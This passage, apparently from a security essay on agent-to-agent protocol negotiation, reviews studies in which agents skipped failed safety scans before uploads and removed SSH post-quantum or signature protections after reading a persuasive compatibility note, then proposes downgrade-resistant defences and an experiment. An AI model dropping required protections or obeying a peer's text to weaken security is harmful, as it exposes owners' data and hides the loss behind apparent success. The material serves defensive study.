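The closest evidence concerns tool failures. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose tasks included a safety step, such as scanning a report before uploading it. When they made that step fail, without telling the agents to skip it, the agents performed the sensitive action without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16 per cent). When the faults were random, the agents did so in 9 of 247 runs (4 per cent). In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed its task, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen a success.

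In a further test, Ma and colleagues found 68 runs in which an agent received genuine notice that a protection was missing and still planned to go ahead. Their defence, ARGUS, keeps the safety requirements outside the agent's plan. The agent may replace a failed scanner with another one, but a separate program checks for a valid scan immediately before the upload. In their evaluation, the 288 runs without this check produced 97 violations, and the 576 runs with it produced none. These agents had changed tools, not languages, so the rates don't carry over to Agora. The experiment does show that a failure can lead an agent to drop a protection even when nobody tries to persuade it.

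Agents can also be persuaded to remove protections. In *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026), agents edited the settings of an SSH server that offered post-quantum key exchange, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. Some agents first read a note recommending an older method for compatibility. Agents running on GPT-5.1 removed the protection in 40 of 40 runs after reading this note and in none of 40 after reading a neutral one. Claude Sonnet 5 never removed it in 30 runs, but in a separate test the same line of models removed signature checks on software releases in 20 of 20 runs.

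The server still starts and accepts connections without post-quantum protection, so ordinary tests don't reveal the loss. A peer that negotiates in natural language can also cite compatibility to argue for a weaker protocol, and compatibility is often a good reason. Adding a line stating the required policy to the agent's instructions reduced GPT-5.1's rate to 0 of 40, which suggests that owners should specify their minimum requirements before a negotiation starts.

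### Is natural language the weaker state?

SSL 3.0 does the same job as TLS 1.2 with worse protection, so falling back to it reduces security. Natural language and generated routines, however, have different dangers. An agent that returns to natural language stops running code based on a stranger's text, which could make it safer, particularly if the routine had access to files or a database. After a failed test, the alternative to plain messages is often a routine already known to be faulty, so discarding it, as DelftClaw does, is sound whatever happens next.

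Natural language, however, exposes the model to the peer's text in every message rather than just once, so even a small risk per message can add up over a long conversation.

What the model can do matters more than the language it reads. With no tools and no private data, it can pass on a false forecast but can't empty an account. The comparison therefore depends on the limits on each side:

| | Model has no tools or private data | Model can act on the owner's behalf |
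|---|---|---|
| Routine is confined and checks its input strictly | Little difference in possible damage | Natural language is probably weaker |
| Routine can reach files or accounts | Natural language is probably safer | Neither is safe |

Agora and DelftClaw are most worrying in the top right-hand cell. DelftClaw restricts its generated code, but after a failure, a personal assistant with access to its owner's data takes over. A safer fallback would send the peer's message to a model without tools, which fills in a fixed form for the main agent, as Abdelnabi and colleagues do.

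Fallback also brings back the cost of calling a model for every message, which an owner can limit with a budget for each peer.

### What a downgrade-resistant negotiation would need

The repairs to TLS and SSH suggest most of the requirements, and the possibility of a hostile peer adds the rest. If Alice and Bob wanted to protect the negotiation of their weather protocol, they would need to do the following:

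1. *List every option, including natural language.* Each agent signs a list of the protocols and versions it accepts. Falling back is then a choice on the record and not just the result of an error.

2. *Sign the whole negotiation.* The final agreement includes a hash of all the messages, with failed attempts and retries. The agents sign it with long-term keys that they didn't negotiate.

3. *Set a minimum locally.* Alice's owner decides in advance which options are acceptable for each kind of task. Alice might accept a forecast in plain English but refuse to discuss payments that way, whatever Bob offers or signs.

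4. *Keep the same limits after a failure.* Fallback must not give the model more tools, more data or a larger budget than the routine had. As in ARGUS, a program outside the model enforces this.

5. *Remember and report.* Alice records the best protocol that has worked with Bob and tells the owner if Bob stops supporting it.

6. *Retire old versions.* Each version has an end date, after which agents refuse it.

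The first two steps protect honest agents from an attacker between them. The third and fourth also work against a hostile Bob, because they don't depend on anything Bob says. None of the protocols above requires all six steps. The third step will sometimes end a conversation that fallback would have saved, an outcome Agora was designed to avoid.

An experiment could show whether that cost is justified. Researchers would give the same agents the same tasks on an isolated network with some hostile peers, under three rules: use a routine and stop if it fails, use a routine and fall back to natural language, or use natural language throughout. They would separately vary whether the routine is confined and whether the model that reads messages has tools. They would record the cost, the number of completed tasks, and the total harm from an agent's dealings with each peer, including any harm that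 occurs while the model reads the specification.

If the second rule led to more harm than the first, that would mean fallback is less safe than refusing. If it also led to more harm than using natural language throughout, the routine would be adding to the danger. Each group would need about 770 independent peers to distinguish a harm rate of 3 per cent from one of 1 per cent by the usual statistical standards.
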